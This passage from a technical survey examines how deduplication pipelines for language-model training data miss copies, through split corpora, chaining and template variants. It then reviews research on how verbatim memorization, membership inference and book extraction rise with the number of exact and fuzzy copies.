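At p = 0.5, half of the redundant copies in pairs survive, compared with 9% in clusters of five and 0.2% in clusters of ten. Independent search misses therefore leave copies mainly in small clusters.

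### Comparing new documents with kept ones

Online pipelines don't build a graph. FOLD, the system by Bore and colleagues, checks each new document only against those it has kept. It can't use a deleted copy to catch a later one, so it leaves more copies at the same p.

PUFFER, Yang and colleagues' system, falls in between. It processes a corpus as a series of releases and keeps the band keys of documents it deleted as copies of ones in earlier releases, so that operators can later withdraw a release without rebuilding the index. A new document can therefore match a deleted one. The table shows the average number of documents left from ten copies that arrive one at a time, or one per release.

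| Rule | p = 0.92 | p = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Join all flagged pairs into components | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Compare with every earlier copy, kept or deleted | 1.09 | 2.00 |
| Compare only with kept copies | 1.54 | 3.25 |

Under the last rule, the nine later copies at first have only one document to match, so each has an 8% chance of getting through at p = 0.92. Once a second copy gets in, the chance for the next one drops to 0.64%. The number of survivors therefore grows very slowly with cluster size. At p = 0.5, about ten of a thousand copies survive.

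### Misses that come together

Real misses are not independent, partly because of how banding works. Suppose ten websites each make their own small edits to one article, so that any two versions have a similarity of 0.8. Two versions rarely match on a band unless both still have the original article's hashes there. Each version agrees with the original at about 89% of positions. With nine bands of 13 hashes, a version keeps a given band intact about 23% of the time, and about one version in ten has no intact band and so almost no way to match the others. The ten versions therefore leave roughly one extra document on average, compared with 0.11 in the independent model. With 14 bands of 8, fewer than one version in a thousand loses every band, and the ten versions leave only about 0.01 extra documents.

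Page templates cause a larger problem. Suppose three news sites each carry the same 400-word article at four URLs, and each site surrounds it with 200 words of its own menus and notices. Copies on the same site are almost identical, but copies on different sites have a similarity of only about 0.5. The search finds all 18 pairs within sites and none of the 48 pairs between them, so three copies survive, one per site. If all 66 pairs count as duplicates, recall is 27%. The independent model predicts only 1.4 survivors at that recall.

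Milder versions of this are common in news text. Lee and colleagues found a report about New York officials that began with a town's name in one copy and the Associated Press's initials in another. Copies of old books form similar families, such as the clean transcriptions and the scans of one work in Kocur's corpus. Adding copies to either family doesn't help, because no document connects the two.

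### Parts that are never compared

Many developers save memory by splitting a corpus into parts and deduplicating each part separately. If documents go to s parts at random, all k copies of a text miss a given part with probability (1 − 1/s)<sup>k</sup>. Even a perfect search within each part therefore leaves, on average,

s(1 − (1 − 1/s)<sup>k</sup>)

documents. Ten copies spread over 100 parts leave about 9.6. A lone pair leaves 1.99, because its two copies land in the same part only 1% of the time. A text with thousands of copies leaves about 100. Better hashing can't reduce any of these numbers, because the program never compares the copies that remain.

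The best-known example is the first version of RedPajama, which has about 1.2 trillion tokens. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an open reproduction of the training data for Meta's LLaMA model. It combined seven sources, including five yearly snapshots of Common Crawl. The software that prepared the snapshots split each one into parts and deduplicated the parts separately, so a page in all five snapshots could survive five times, and once more in C4, which also comes from Common Crawl.

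For *SlimPajama* (2023), the AI hardware company Cerebras deduplicated RedPajama within and between sources and filtered out very short documents, which together removed 49.6% of the bytes. The job took two and a half days on a 64-core machine and used up to 1.4 TB of memory, which helps explain why others split their data.

*SlimPajama-DC* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) reports duplication rates of 64% for the Common Crawl text, 46% for code from GitHub, 7% for C4, and about 2% or less for books, Wikipedia and the other sources. These rates cover all the duplicates that RedPajama's builders left, including pairs their software missed within a single part. They don't separate copies within a source from copies shared between sources.

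For RedPajama's second version, Weber's team removed exact duplicates across 84 Common Crawl snapshots, working from the newest to the oldest. This cut the better-quality portion by 37%, from 32.8 billion documents to 20.8 billion, before any search for near-duplicates. Much of the reduction came from exact copies between crawls.

*DataComp-LM* (2024) provides the clearest test of how splitting a corpus affects deduplication. It ran MinHash over whole datasets that earlier pipelines had already deduplicated. MinHash found nothing more to remove in the official release of RefinedWeb, a web corpus that was apparently deduplicated in one piece. In *DataComp-LM*'s own version of RefinedWeb, which was deduplicated in 16 parts, MinHash would have removed 45% of 2.0 billion documents, leaving about 1.1 billion, close to the official release's 968 million.

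Corpora built by different groups can share duplicates that deduplicating each corpus separately doesn't remove. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* combined existing web corpora for three languages and deduplicated them together, which removed 41% of the tokens in Arabic, 45% in Turkish and 42% in Hindi. Overlap varied widely by source. In Arabic, 98.5% of documents from a collection of PDF files and 94% of those from a corpus made specifically for Arabic survived, compared with only 53% to 65% of those from the other five sources.

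Yang and colleagues divided 2.5 billion documents into 100 releases and used PUFFER to check each release against itself and all earlier ones. It removed about 2% of the first release and about 40% of the last. The share of duplicates within a single release stayed roughly constant, so deduplicating each release separately would have removed about 2% every time. PUFFER deletes a document if any band matches, without checking how similar the two documents are, so part of the 40% is probably documents whose similarity to their matches is below the usual threshold.

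A corpus can be split in ways that miss fewer duplicates than a random split does. Öhman, Verlinden and colleagues (2023), in *The Nordic Pile*, built a 1.2 TB corpus of Nordic languages, English and code on machines with at most 256 GB of memory. Their software needed memory about three times the size of the data, so they never processed more than 80 GB at once. They divided Swedish into nine parts of at most 40 GB and searched all 36 pairs of parts. They then merged any groups of duplicates that shared a document, which approximates a search of all the Swedish text. They did the same for Danish and Norwegian, with four parts each.

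The team divided English into ten parts and did not compare documents across parts, because its English sources had mostly been deduplicated before and overlapped less. It also tried to put similar data in the same part, which should leave fewer copies than a random split. A random split would leave, on average, 1.9 documents from a pair and 6.5 from ten copies. The team did not compare documents across languages either, assuming that its language detector rarely assigns near-duplicates to different languages. That assumption seems weakest for short texts in Danish and Norwegian, which are very similar in writing.

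Splitting a corpus for near-duplicate detection remains common. The *Olmo 3* team removed exact duplicates, then divided the remaining 12.7 billion documents into 32 parts and ran MinHash on each. *Fine PT-PT Web* deduplicates each source collection separately, and FineWeb's standard method does the same for each snapshot.

### Chaining

The drawback of joining pairs into components is chaining, in which a series of links joins documents that are not near-duplicates of each other and the program deletes all but one.

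In a large family of similar pages, a few false links per page can connect almost all of them. For example, any two pages built from one template might have a similarity of 0.6, which means that about a quarter of each page's shingles are missing from the other. With the settings of *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, roughly three in a million such pairs pass both banding and the check on the signatures. A family of 1,000 pages gets one or two false links, and the program wrongly deletes one or two pages. In a family of a million pages, each page has about three false links. A random graph with an average of three links per point has one component containing about 94% of the points, so the program would keep one page from that component and delete more than 900,000 that are not near-duplicates of it by the pipeline's own definition.

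The calculation assumes independent errors, but developers have found very large clusters. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) lists the eight largest clusters that MinHash found during RefinedWeb's construction, each with hundreds of thousands of documents. One contained different pages, from more than 80 websites, that shared a section of sales text.

*Olmo 3* uses components only as a first grouping. For a component with fewer than 500 documents, it calculates the Jaccard similarity of every pair and forms the final clusters from the results. Comparing every pair in a larger component would take too long, so it applies a stricter banding of 200 bands of 31 hashes. By the banding formula, this still proposes nearly every pair with a similarity of 0.9, but only 18% of pairs at 0.8 and 0.3% at 0.7, which breaks many of the weak links.

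Yang's team avoids the graph because common boilerplate would create enormous components. PUFFER keeps the first document in each group that shares a band and marks the others for deletion. If A and C each match B but not each other, the result depends on their order. When B comes last, A and C both survive, whereas keeping one document per component would leave only one of the three. When B comes between A and C, PUFFER deletes C for matching B, even though it also deletes B. FOLD would keep C because it compares C only with documents it has kept.

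Online rules therefore leave more copies but delete fewer documents that are not duplicates. Under a component rule, adding links can only merge clusters, so raising recall increases the risk of chaining whenever it also lets in false pairs.

### Cluster sizes in real corpora

Which of these errors matters most depends on the size of the clusters. The 418 documents that Kocur deleted came from 411 clusters, so nearly all the clusters were pairs. With clusters that small, almost every pair the search misses leaves an extra copy. *Institutional Books* (2026) found 51.2 million clusters of paragraphs in a collection of scanned library books, with an average of 2.42 paragraphs per cluster. Its figures imply that about 78% of the clusters were pairs. Those pairs held about 55% of the redundant paragraphs.

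Web text has many small clusters of near-duplicates and a few huge ones. In C4, Lee's team found 1.8 million pairs, which outnumbered all the larger clusters combined, but also 280 clusters with over 5,000 documents each. Together these 280 clusters held more than 1.4 million documents, so they had nearly as many redundant copies as the pairs. The largest had 250,933 documents. In the Nordic corpus, most of the documents Öhman's team removed were in small groups, while some of the largest groups were computer-generated mathematics problems.

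The share of documents removed from Olmo 3's data also suggests large clusters. MinHash cut the corpus by 23%, from 12.7 billion documents to 9.8 billion, although it compared documents only within each of 32 parts. If the split were random, a perfect search within the parts would remove only 25% even if every document belonged to a cluster of 20. Either the split put similar pages in the same part, or a large share of the documents had dozens of copies or more.

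Copies left by earlier pipelines show signs of both kinds of error. *Zyda-2* (2024), on a dataset that combines several existing corpora, plots the sizes of the duplicate clusters in each one. The number of clusters drops sharply at a size of about 100. The dataset's makers attribute this to FineWeb's educational subset, which was deduplicated within each Common Crawl snapshot, and to the DataComp-LM corpus, which was deduplicated in ten parts. Deduplicating by snapshot fits a drop near 100, because a page that recurs in every crawl leaves one copy per snapshot, and Common Crawl had published 84 snapshots by April 2023. In two other corpora, the number of clusters falls steeply with size but without a sudden drop, as expected if most remaining duplicates came from independent search misses. The makers think these clusters come from either such misses or false positives in their own search.

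*FineWeb2* points out that smaller datasets have smaller clusters, so a sample misrepresents the cluster sizes in the full corpus. A random 1% of a corpus contains about ten members of a cluster of 1,000, but has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing both members of a given lone pair. A recall test on a few million documents therefore covers a different mix of clusters from the one in a corpus of billions.

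The largest clusters also dominate pairwise recall. The biggest cluster in C4 contains about 31 billion pairs, compared with only 1.8 million lone pairs. Across these clusters, a search that found every pair in the big cluster but no lone pairs would have a recall above 99.99% and leave 1.8 million redundant copies. Finding every lone pair but only a random 1% of the pairs in the big cluster would give a recall of about 1% and leave no redundant copies in these clusters, because each document in the big cluster would still be linked to about 2,500 others.

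## How verbatim memorization grows with the number of copies

A missed pair leaves two copies of a text in the training data, while deduplicating a corpus in 100 separate parts can leave 100 copies, one in each part. The difference in harm depends on how steeply memorization rises with repetition. Researchers first studied this by counting the copies already in a corpus, and later by adding copies themselves.

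### Ways to measure memorization

The most common measure is the prefix test, in which a model is given the start of a training passage and has to continue it. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) had the model always choose the most likely next token and found that the result depends on the length of the prefix. On test passages that over-represented repeated text, a model with 6 billion parameters completed 33% verbatim with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450. Testing with a single prefix length therefore gives only a lower bound on what the model has stored.

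Always choosing the most likely token shows only whether the model reproduces the true continuation. Multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to each token of that continuation gives the chance of producing all of it by random sampling. If every token in a 50-token continuation has a probability of 90%, that chance is about 0.5%.

Exact matching can misjudge borderline passages. According to *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), small numerical differences in hardware and software can affect whether a passage passes a strict 32-token test. *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* (Duan, Khona and colleagues, 2025) instead counts the token edits needed to turn the model's continuation into the true one.

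The test also counts some guesses as memorization. In their 2026 paper on extractable memorization, Cooper and colleagues gave the 32-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 the openings of Wikipedia passages. The model produced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.5% of the passages that were in its training data and for about 1.8% of comparable passages that were not. So about 24% of the apparent extractions were probably guesses at predictable text.

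Researchers can also measure memorization through free generation, which needs no prefix from the training data. They let the model write and count the tokens that fall within passages, usually at least 50 tokens long, that also appear verbatim in the training data. This is closer to what an ordinary user might see.

Membership inference tests whether a model's outputs reveal that a text was in its training data. A simple version scores each text by how well the model predicts it. The usual measure of success is the AUC, the chance that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC can be well above 0.5 even for texts the model can't reproduce.

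### Early studies of repeated text

Lee and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each of three versions of C4: the original, one without near-duplicate documents, and one without repeated 50-token passages. They generated 100,000 unprompted samples of up to 512 tokens from each model and counted the tokens that were part of 50-token runs copied from the training data.

| Training data | Copied tokens after one pass | After two passes |
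|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Removing about 3% of the documents cut copying tenfold after one pass over the training data, so a small part of the corpus had caused most of it. After two passes the reduction was only sixfold. The team trained one model of this size on each version of the corpus, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

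Some effect of repetition remained after deduplication. Lee and colleagues also prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of training documents. For documents with duplicates, the model trained on the original C4 produced a close copy of the true continuation more than 40% of the time. Both models trained on deduplicated data copied far less, but they still copied more often for documents with duplicates in the original corpus than for unique ones.

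In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) compared how often 100-character sequences occur in training data with how often models generate them. They sampled text from models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and calculated how often each sequence would appear if a model wrote as much text as it had trained on. A sequence with ten copies in the training data was generated about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one, whereas a model that reproduced its training data in proportion would generate it only ten times as often. In that range, the rate rises roughly with the cube of the number of copies, although even heavily repeated sequences were generated less often than they occurred in the training data.

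Part of that steepness may come from the kind of text that gets repeated. Licences, menus and disclaimers are more predictable than ordinary prose, so a model may reproduce them more readily at any number of copies. Carlini and colleagues found that T5 models, which were trained on C4, completed passages with 138 to 158 copies more easily than passages with 159 to 196, because most of the less repeated group consisted of whitespace. When Kandpal and colleagues doubled the number of training passes, the rate only tripled, whereas under a cube rule doubling the copies would raise it eightfold. Passes and copies may have different effects, or the cube rule may partly reflect the type of text.

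The same study found that membership inference also works better on sequences with more copies. The AUC was close to 0.5 for sequences the model had seen once and reached 0.90 for heavily repeated ones. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the best score identified 10% of the single-copy sequences and up to 60% of the heavily repeated ones. So even when the AUC is near chance, the model may remember a few texts well.

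Kandpal and colleagues also tested two of Lee's models by generating a million samples from each. The model trained on the original C4 produced 1,427,212 different 400-character sequences from its training data, while the one trained without repeated passages produced 68,090, about a twentieth as many. This confirms Lee's result with another measure, but it is not an independent replication because it used the same models.

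Carlini and colleagues used the prefix test on models trained on the Pile, an 825 GB text collection. They grouped passages by number of copies, from two to about 900, with 1,000 passages in each group. The share that a model could complete rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. A 2.7-billion-parameter model given 150 tokens of context completed 53.6% of the passages with 100 copies.

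A tenfold increase in parameters raised memorization by about 19 percentage points. To check how much of this was guessing, the team gave the same passages to GPT-2 models, which had been trained on other data. GPT-2 completed about 6%, compared with 40% for a Pile-trained model of similar size.

### Passages with more than 100 copies

Carlini and colleagues then ran the prefix test on Lee's three models, grouping passages by how often they had occurred in the original C4. Of the passages with fewer than 35 copies, the model trained without repeated passages completed 1.2%, and the model trained on the original data completed 3.6%. Above about 100 copies, deduplication no longer helped. Passages that had originally occurred at least 408 times were significantly easier to extract than those with fewer copies, even from models trained on deduplicated data.

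The most likely explanation is that many copies of these passages survived. Independent search misses can't account for this, because they leave almost no copies in large clusters. Lee's search was also unusually thorough, with 450 bands of 20 hashes. By the banding formula, that setting flags 99.5% of document pairs with a similarity of 0.8 as candidates.

Duplicates that fall outside a search's definition are a better explanation. A search for near-duplicate documents misses a paragraph that 400 otherwise different pages share, and a search for exact passages misses a template in which a name or date changes every few dozen tokens. A passage with 400 exact copies probably also has many altered ones, which would remain after exact deduplication.

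Carlini and colleagues similarly suggest that deduplication at this scale is always imperfect, and that different valid definitions of a duplicate leave some copies behind. They did not count the copies left in the deduplicated data, so this explanation is unconfirmed. Predictable text could also explain part of the result, since a model can complete a run of whitespace or a common licence without relying much on repetition. Separating these causes would require an experiment that repeats similar texts different numbers of times in the training data.

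### The Hubble experiment

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, assigned the number of copies at random. They trained language models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text, into which they had inserted book passages, news-related Wikipedia passages, invented biographies and other material. Each inserted text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. To keep the copy counts accurate, the team first removed 7,540 web documents that matched the planned insertions. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus. The team also trained matching models without the insertions as controls.

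The table gives the AUC of the simple prediction test for models trained on 500 billion tokens. The book passages come from little-read Project Gutenberg books, and the comparison texts are passages or biographies of the same kind with zero copies.

| Text and model | 1 copy | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book passages, 1 billion parameters | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Book passages, 8 billion | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
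| Biographies, 1 billion | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Biographies, 8 billion | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A control model with 8 billion parameters, which had seen none of these texts, had an AUC between 0.49 and 0.55 on the same groups of book passages. The effect of one copy of a passage is therefore indistinguishable from noise in this test. As the number of copies grows, the AUC stays almost flat at first, then climbs from near chance to near certainty over about a sixteenfold increase.

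Making the model eight times larger had about the same effect as quadrupling the number of copies. The smaller model needed 64 copies of a book passage to reach the 0.73 that the larger one reached with 16, and the gap was similar for the biographies. Only two sizes were tested, so it is unclear whether this relationship holds for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. If it does, very large models could memorize texts from only a few copies.

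A model needs more copies of a passage to reproduce it verbatim than for its memorization to be detectable. On the Wikipedia passages, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens predicted passages with four copies significantly better than unseen ones, but it began to reproduce passages exactly only at 16 copies. After 16 copies of a biography, it could also pick out a missing detail almost every time if the prompt supplied the rest of the biography. With only the person's name in the prompt, accuracy was much lower.

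### Corpus size and timing

Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts, with the same numbers of copies, into a smaller and a larger corpus. On nearly every test, memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies when the corpus was larger. They conclude that the risk depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus, and they recommend training on more data (dilution) as a safeguard alongside deduplication.

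Dilution protects a text only if its number of copies stays the same as the corpus grows, as with a private document posted on one website. A page that recurs in every Common Crawl snapshot gains a copy with each added snapshot unless the developer deduplicates across snapshots.

Memorization also depends on when the copies appear during training. The team trained six more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, inserting all the copies within a single half or quarter of training. The final model showed no measurable memorization of texts inserted only in the first quarter. Texts inserted only in the last quarter were easier to extract than texts spread over the whole run. In saved versions of the models, memorization of texts with 256 copies rose as the copies arrived, peaked at the last one and then declined. Wei and colleagues therefore suggest placing sensitive text early in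 training.

Early placement looks less safe in *Apertus* (2025), the report on a family of open multilingual models. Book passages were inserted up to 128 times, and those inserted during the first 9 trillion tokens appeared to be more strongly memorized than those inserted during the next 3 trillion, the opposite of the Hubble result.

Developers can control the training method as well as the number of copies. The Apertus models were trained with Goldfish loss, which skips some tokens when calculating the model's error so that the model never learns a passage in full. Although early and late insertions appeared to differ, the final models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters reproduced none of the passages verbatim. Their output was no closer to passages with 128 copies than to passages that weren't in the training data.

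### From surviving copies to memorization

The next table uses the Hubble results to estimate how strongly a model would memorize text at the survivor counts from the previous section. Each score is a range between the scores measured for book passages at the two nearest copy counts, except in the last row, which assumes that memorization at 1,000 copies is at least as strong as at 256.

| Failure | Copies left | AUC, 1 billion parameters | AUC, 8 billion |
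|---|---|---|---|
| A search misses a lone pair | 2 | 0.50–0.52 | 0.54–0.56 |
| A search misses half of the pairs among ten copies, then joins the rest into components | about 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Ten copies go to 100 separate parts at random | 9.6 | 0.50–0.55 | 0.56–0.73 |
| Thousands of copies go to 100 separate parts | about 100 | 0.73–1.00 | 1.00 |
| A document search leaves one clause in 1,000 different contracts | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

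Missing a single pair of near-duplicates makes almost no difference to either model. The failures that matter let a large cluster through, either because the program never compares the copies or because they fall outside its definition of a near-duplicate. The scores are only a guide, since the planted copies were identical, while copies that survive deduplication often differ by a few words and may increase memorization less.

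The contrast is greater in free generation. If the cube rule from Kandpal and colleagues held up to 100 copies, a model would generate one text with 100 copies as often as 125,000 two-copy texts combined. Even if the rate rose only with the square of the number of copies, the figure would be 2,500.

Pairs matter more when counting how many different texts someone could extract with the right prefix. If each doubling of copies adds the same amount to the risk of extraction, as in the trend Carlini and colleagues found, going from one copy to two raises a text's risk as much as going from 50 to 100. C4 had far more lone pairs than large clusters, so missing many pairs could expose more texts than missing a few large clusters.

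The Hubble curves suggest that, at least for book passages, the first doubling of copies adds much less memorization than later doublings. Carlini's team also found that models rarely reproduced strings with only a few copies. But on the biographies, the larger Hubble model did better with four copies than with one. Near-duplicate pairs that detection misses could therefore matter more as models grow.

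### Texts that a model has seen once

Perfect deduplication would still leave one copy of each text, and Duan and colleagues studied whether a model can memorize a text from that copy alone. They used models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters trained on deduplicated data and selected sequences that appeared early in training. To exclude trivial text, they kept only sequences that a compression program could shrink by no more than a fifth. They gave successive saved versions of each model 32 tokens of context and counted the edits needed to turn the 64 tokens each version generated next into the true ones.

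Repeated text still made up most of what the models memorized. But the team also found many complex sequences that the models had apparently memorized from one exposure and retained for the rest of training. Some seemed to disappear and then return later without another exposure. Small random changes to a model's parameters could also bring back sequences that it no longer reproduced. A text that a model seems to have forgotten may therefore still be recoverable, which is another reason to be cautious about placing sensitive text early in training.

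The model may have seen near-duplicates of some sequences counted as appearing only once. Duan and colleagues give two examples of complex sequences in this group: an automatic Spanish-language reply from Ubuntu chat rooms and a blog disclaimer telling readers to check product claims with the manufacturer. Both look like stock text that appears on many pages in slightly different versions. For the chat reply, one saved model produced what looks like another version of the same message. Duan and colleagues repeated their analysis after removing sequences that shared a run of at least 30 tokens with other training text, but that filter would miss near-duplicates with edits frequent enough to break up every such run.

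*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) gives another reason to doubt some of these cases. It identified passages, especially licences, that a 1-billion-parameter model could complete for 25 tokens, then removed every verbatim occurrence of 1,000 of them from the training data and trained the model again. The new model still completed a significant share of the 1,000 word for word. It had presumably learned them from altered copies or could predict them from similar text, so completing a passage verbatim doesn't prove that a model saw that exact passage even once.

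Memorization from a single copy seems rare in models of this size, but Kandpal's team could still identify 10% of single-copy sequences with few false alarms. Deduplication can't help with those sequences. If the text is a password or a medical record, the developer has to remove the remaining copy or change how the model trains, as the Apertus team did.

### Whole books

The longest texts that researchers have recovered from language models are books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles. They counted part of a book as extractable if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing a 50-token passage containing it when prompted with the preceding 50 tokens.

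Most models had memorized little of most books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model trained on Books3. The team could extract about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and effectively all of George Orwell's *1984* from it, but only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. They also used it to generate a nearly exact copy of the whole Harry Potter book from the book's first few words. Meta reported that it had deduplicated the web pages in Llama 3's training data by URL, document and line.

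Commercial models can contain whole books too. In tests run in August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026, *Extracting books from production language models*) recovered 95.8% of the same Harry Potter book nearly verbatim from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them. Across 11 books still in copyright, most attempts recovered 10% or less, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced almost all of two of the books.

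There is good evidence that models memorized short quotations because the quotations were widely copied. Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books, could complete four passages in a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. The passages were famous quotations that appear on many websites, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. The seven largest models in the study also memorized the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both containing well-known quotes that Cooper and colleagues confirmed are widely copied online.

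For whole books, the evidence that extra copies increase memorization is only suggestive. The most memorized books were often very popular. Cooper and colleagues had included popular books because they suspected that copies from other sources would increase memorization, but they did not count those copies. The Hubble experiment offers some indirect support, because Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and little-read books equally often. The 1-billion-parameter model memorized both about equally well, and the larger model memorized the popular ones only slightly better. So popularity seems to matter mainly when it brings extra copies, at least for short passages and fairly small models.

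Copies of the books alone can't explain the differences between models. About half of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, compared with about 4% to 6% from Chinese models of similar size. Those models may not have trained on the whole book, but Meta's own models differ too. The largest version of the original Llama also trained on Books3, and 25% of the Harry Potter book was extractable from it with a probability of at least 1%, compared with 91% from Llama 3.1 70B. Llama 3.1 trained on roughly ten times as much text, which by itself would have diluted the book and reduced memorization. Either the book appeared more often in its training, through extra copies or repeated passes, or something else in its training made it memorize more.

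Deduplication could easily leave extra copies of a book's text. The Harry Potter book has 17 chapters, so a web page with one chapter has a Jaccard similarity of about 0.06 with the complete text. Near-duplicate detection at the document level would keep both. Testing whether this happened would require counting full and partial copies in Llama's training data, which Meta has not released.

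## Memorization from passages that are almost the same

The Hubble team measured how identical copies of a passage affect a model's memorization of it. Shilov and colleagues, in their study of mosaic memory, measured how much fuzzy duplicates add to that memorization. Most fuzzy duplicates are definition misses.

### The value of one fuzzy duplicate

The team had Llama 2 7B, a Meta language model, write 200 new passages of exactly 100 tokens, so that no model could have seen them before. It flipped a coin for each passage to decide whether to include it in the training data. It inserted each chosen passage into one of 100 public-domain books, as one exact copy and nine fuzzy duplicates at random places. It then trained an existing model further on these books, 8.8 million tokens in all, for a single pass.

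To test what the model had memorized, the team divided the model's prediction error on each original passage by that of Llama 2 7B, which had not been trained on the books. A low ratio suggests that the passage was in the training data. For the open model GPT-Neo 1.3B, this membership inference test had an AUC of 0.61 for passages with one exact copy and 0.96 for passages with ten. The AUC was 0.92 for passages with one exact copy and nine fuzzy duplicates, each with ten tokens replaced.

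AUC doesn't rise in proportion to the number of copies, so the team converted it. They trained the model with every number of exact copies from one to ten and looked up the number, ν, that gave the same AUC as the mixture. The mixture always includes one exact copy, so the value of each of the nine fuzzy duplicates is

ρ = (ν − 1) / 9

In one run, the mixture caused as much memorization as 6.36 exact copies, so ρ was 5.36/9, or 0.60. On average, each fuzzy duplicate added as much memorization as 0.60 of an exact copy.

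The experiments covered four models with between one and three billion parameters, from EleutherAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta. With a tenth of the tokens replaced, ρ ranged from 0.60 to 0.65. With half replaced, it was still 0.13 to 0.19. Changing the learning rate changed the AUC considerably but hardly affected ρ.

The table gives ρ in GPT-Neo 1.3B for several kinds of change. The last two columns give the approximate Jaccard similarity between the changed passage and the original, assuming the passage repeats no tokens.

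| Change to the 100-token passage | ρ | Similarity, 5-token shingles | Similarity, 13-token shingles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token replaced | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| 20 tokens replaced | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1 random token between 20-token pieces | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| 10 random tokens between 20-token pieces | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
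| 1 random token between all tokens | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| 10-token pieces shuffled | 0.44 | about 0.5 | under 0.1 |

At a threshold of 0.8, only the passage with one replaced token would count as a duplicate, and only with the shorter shingles. The usual pipeline compares whole documents, so it would detect even less than these similarities suggest. In another test, the team deleted 20 evenly spaced tokens, so that no run of five tokens survived. The similarity with five-token shingles is zero, but ρ was 0.38.

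A model could get some of this benefit by learning each piece of the passage separately. To check, the team scattered the same 20-token pieces independently through the training data. This gave a ρ of 0.48, compared with 0.83 when only single random tokens separated the pieces, so the model had learned to connect them across the noise. Order also mattered, as ρ fell to about 0.53 in the shuffling tests once a tenth of all token pairs had swapped their order. But ten-token pieces in a thoroughly shuffled order still gave a higher ρ than scattered ones, 0.44 compared with 0.31.

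Fuzzy duplicates also made passages easier to extract. The team gave GPT-Neo 2.7B the first 50 tokens of each passage and scored its continuation by BLEU, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The average was 0.06 after one exact copy, 0.31 after ten, and 0.17 after one exact copy and nine fuzzy duplicates with ten tokens replaced in each. The fuzzy duplicates therefore gave about 45% of the gain from nine more exact copies. This is somewhat less than expected from ρ, although BLEU may not rise evenly with the number of copies. After ten exact copies, the model reproduced only five of the 100 passages word for word.

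### Fuzzy duplicates in a cleaned corpus

Shilov's team then looked for fuzzy duplicates in SlimPajama, from which Cerebras had already removed near-duplicate documents. Using a suffix array, they found more than 700,000 different 100-token sequences that each occurred at least 1,000 times. These may come from far fewer texts, since a single 1,100-token licence contains 1,001 overlapping sequences of that length.

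The team picked 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each, leaving out those that mostly repeat a few tokens. It slid a 100-token window over 5% of the corpus, counted the passages within 50 token edits of each sequence, and scaled the counts up to the full corpus. On average, a sequence had about 4,000 fuzzy duplicates within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Many came from templated text, such as Wikipedia articles on French communes that differ only in the name and a few facts.

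At up to 14 edits, ρ was between 0.6 and 1.0 in the experiments. The 4,000 closest fuzzy duplicates are therefore worth

4,000 × 0.6 = 2,400 to 4,000 × 1.0 = 4,000

exact copies, or two to four times as many as the 1,000 that an exact search finds. The remaining passages, roughly 20,000 of them with a ρ of 0.2 to 0.4, would add another 4,000 to 8,000.

To check that ρ holds for real text, the team repeated the experiment with 50 sequences from SlimPajama and their fuzzy duplicates. ρ was 0.71 for passages within ten edits, 0.67 for those 21 to 30 edits away, and 0.32 for those 41 to 50 edits away. The 0.67 is well above the 0.40 to 0.45 for passages with 20 to 25 replaced tokens, probably because real edits cluster in names, dates and inserted phrases, which leaves longer stretches of the original intact.

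Multiplying ρ by thousands of copies still extrapolates far beyond the nine fuzzy duplicates the team used to measure it. Fuzzy duplicates also add little to the memorization of a passage with 1,000 exact copies, since 256 copies were enough to give a near-perfect AUC on the Hubble models. They matter more once a developer has removed the exact duplicates.

Some developers delete any run of 50 tokens that occurs elsewhere, but two well-placed edits to a 100-token passage leave no run that long to match. Shilov's team estimated that, after such a filter, an average of 2,500 fuzzy duplicates within 20 edits would remain for each sequence, and 6,000 within 30. If each counts as 0.3 of an exact copy (ρ = 0.3), these are equivalent to 750 and 1,800 exact copies, still well above 256.

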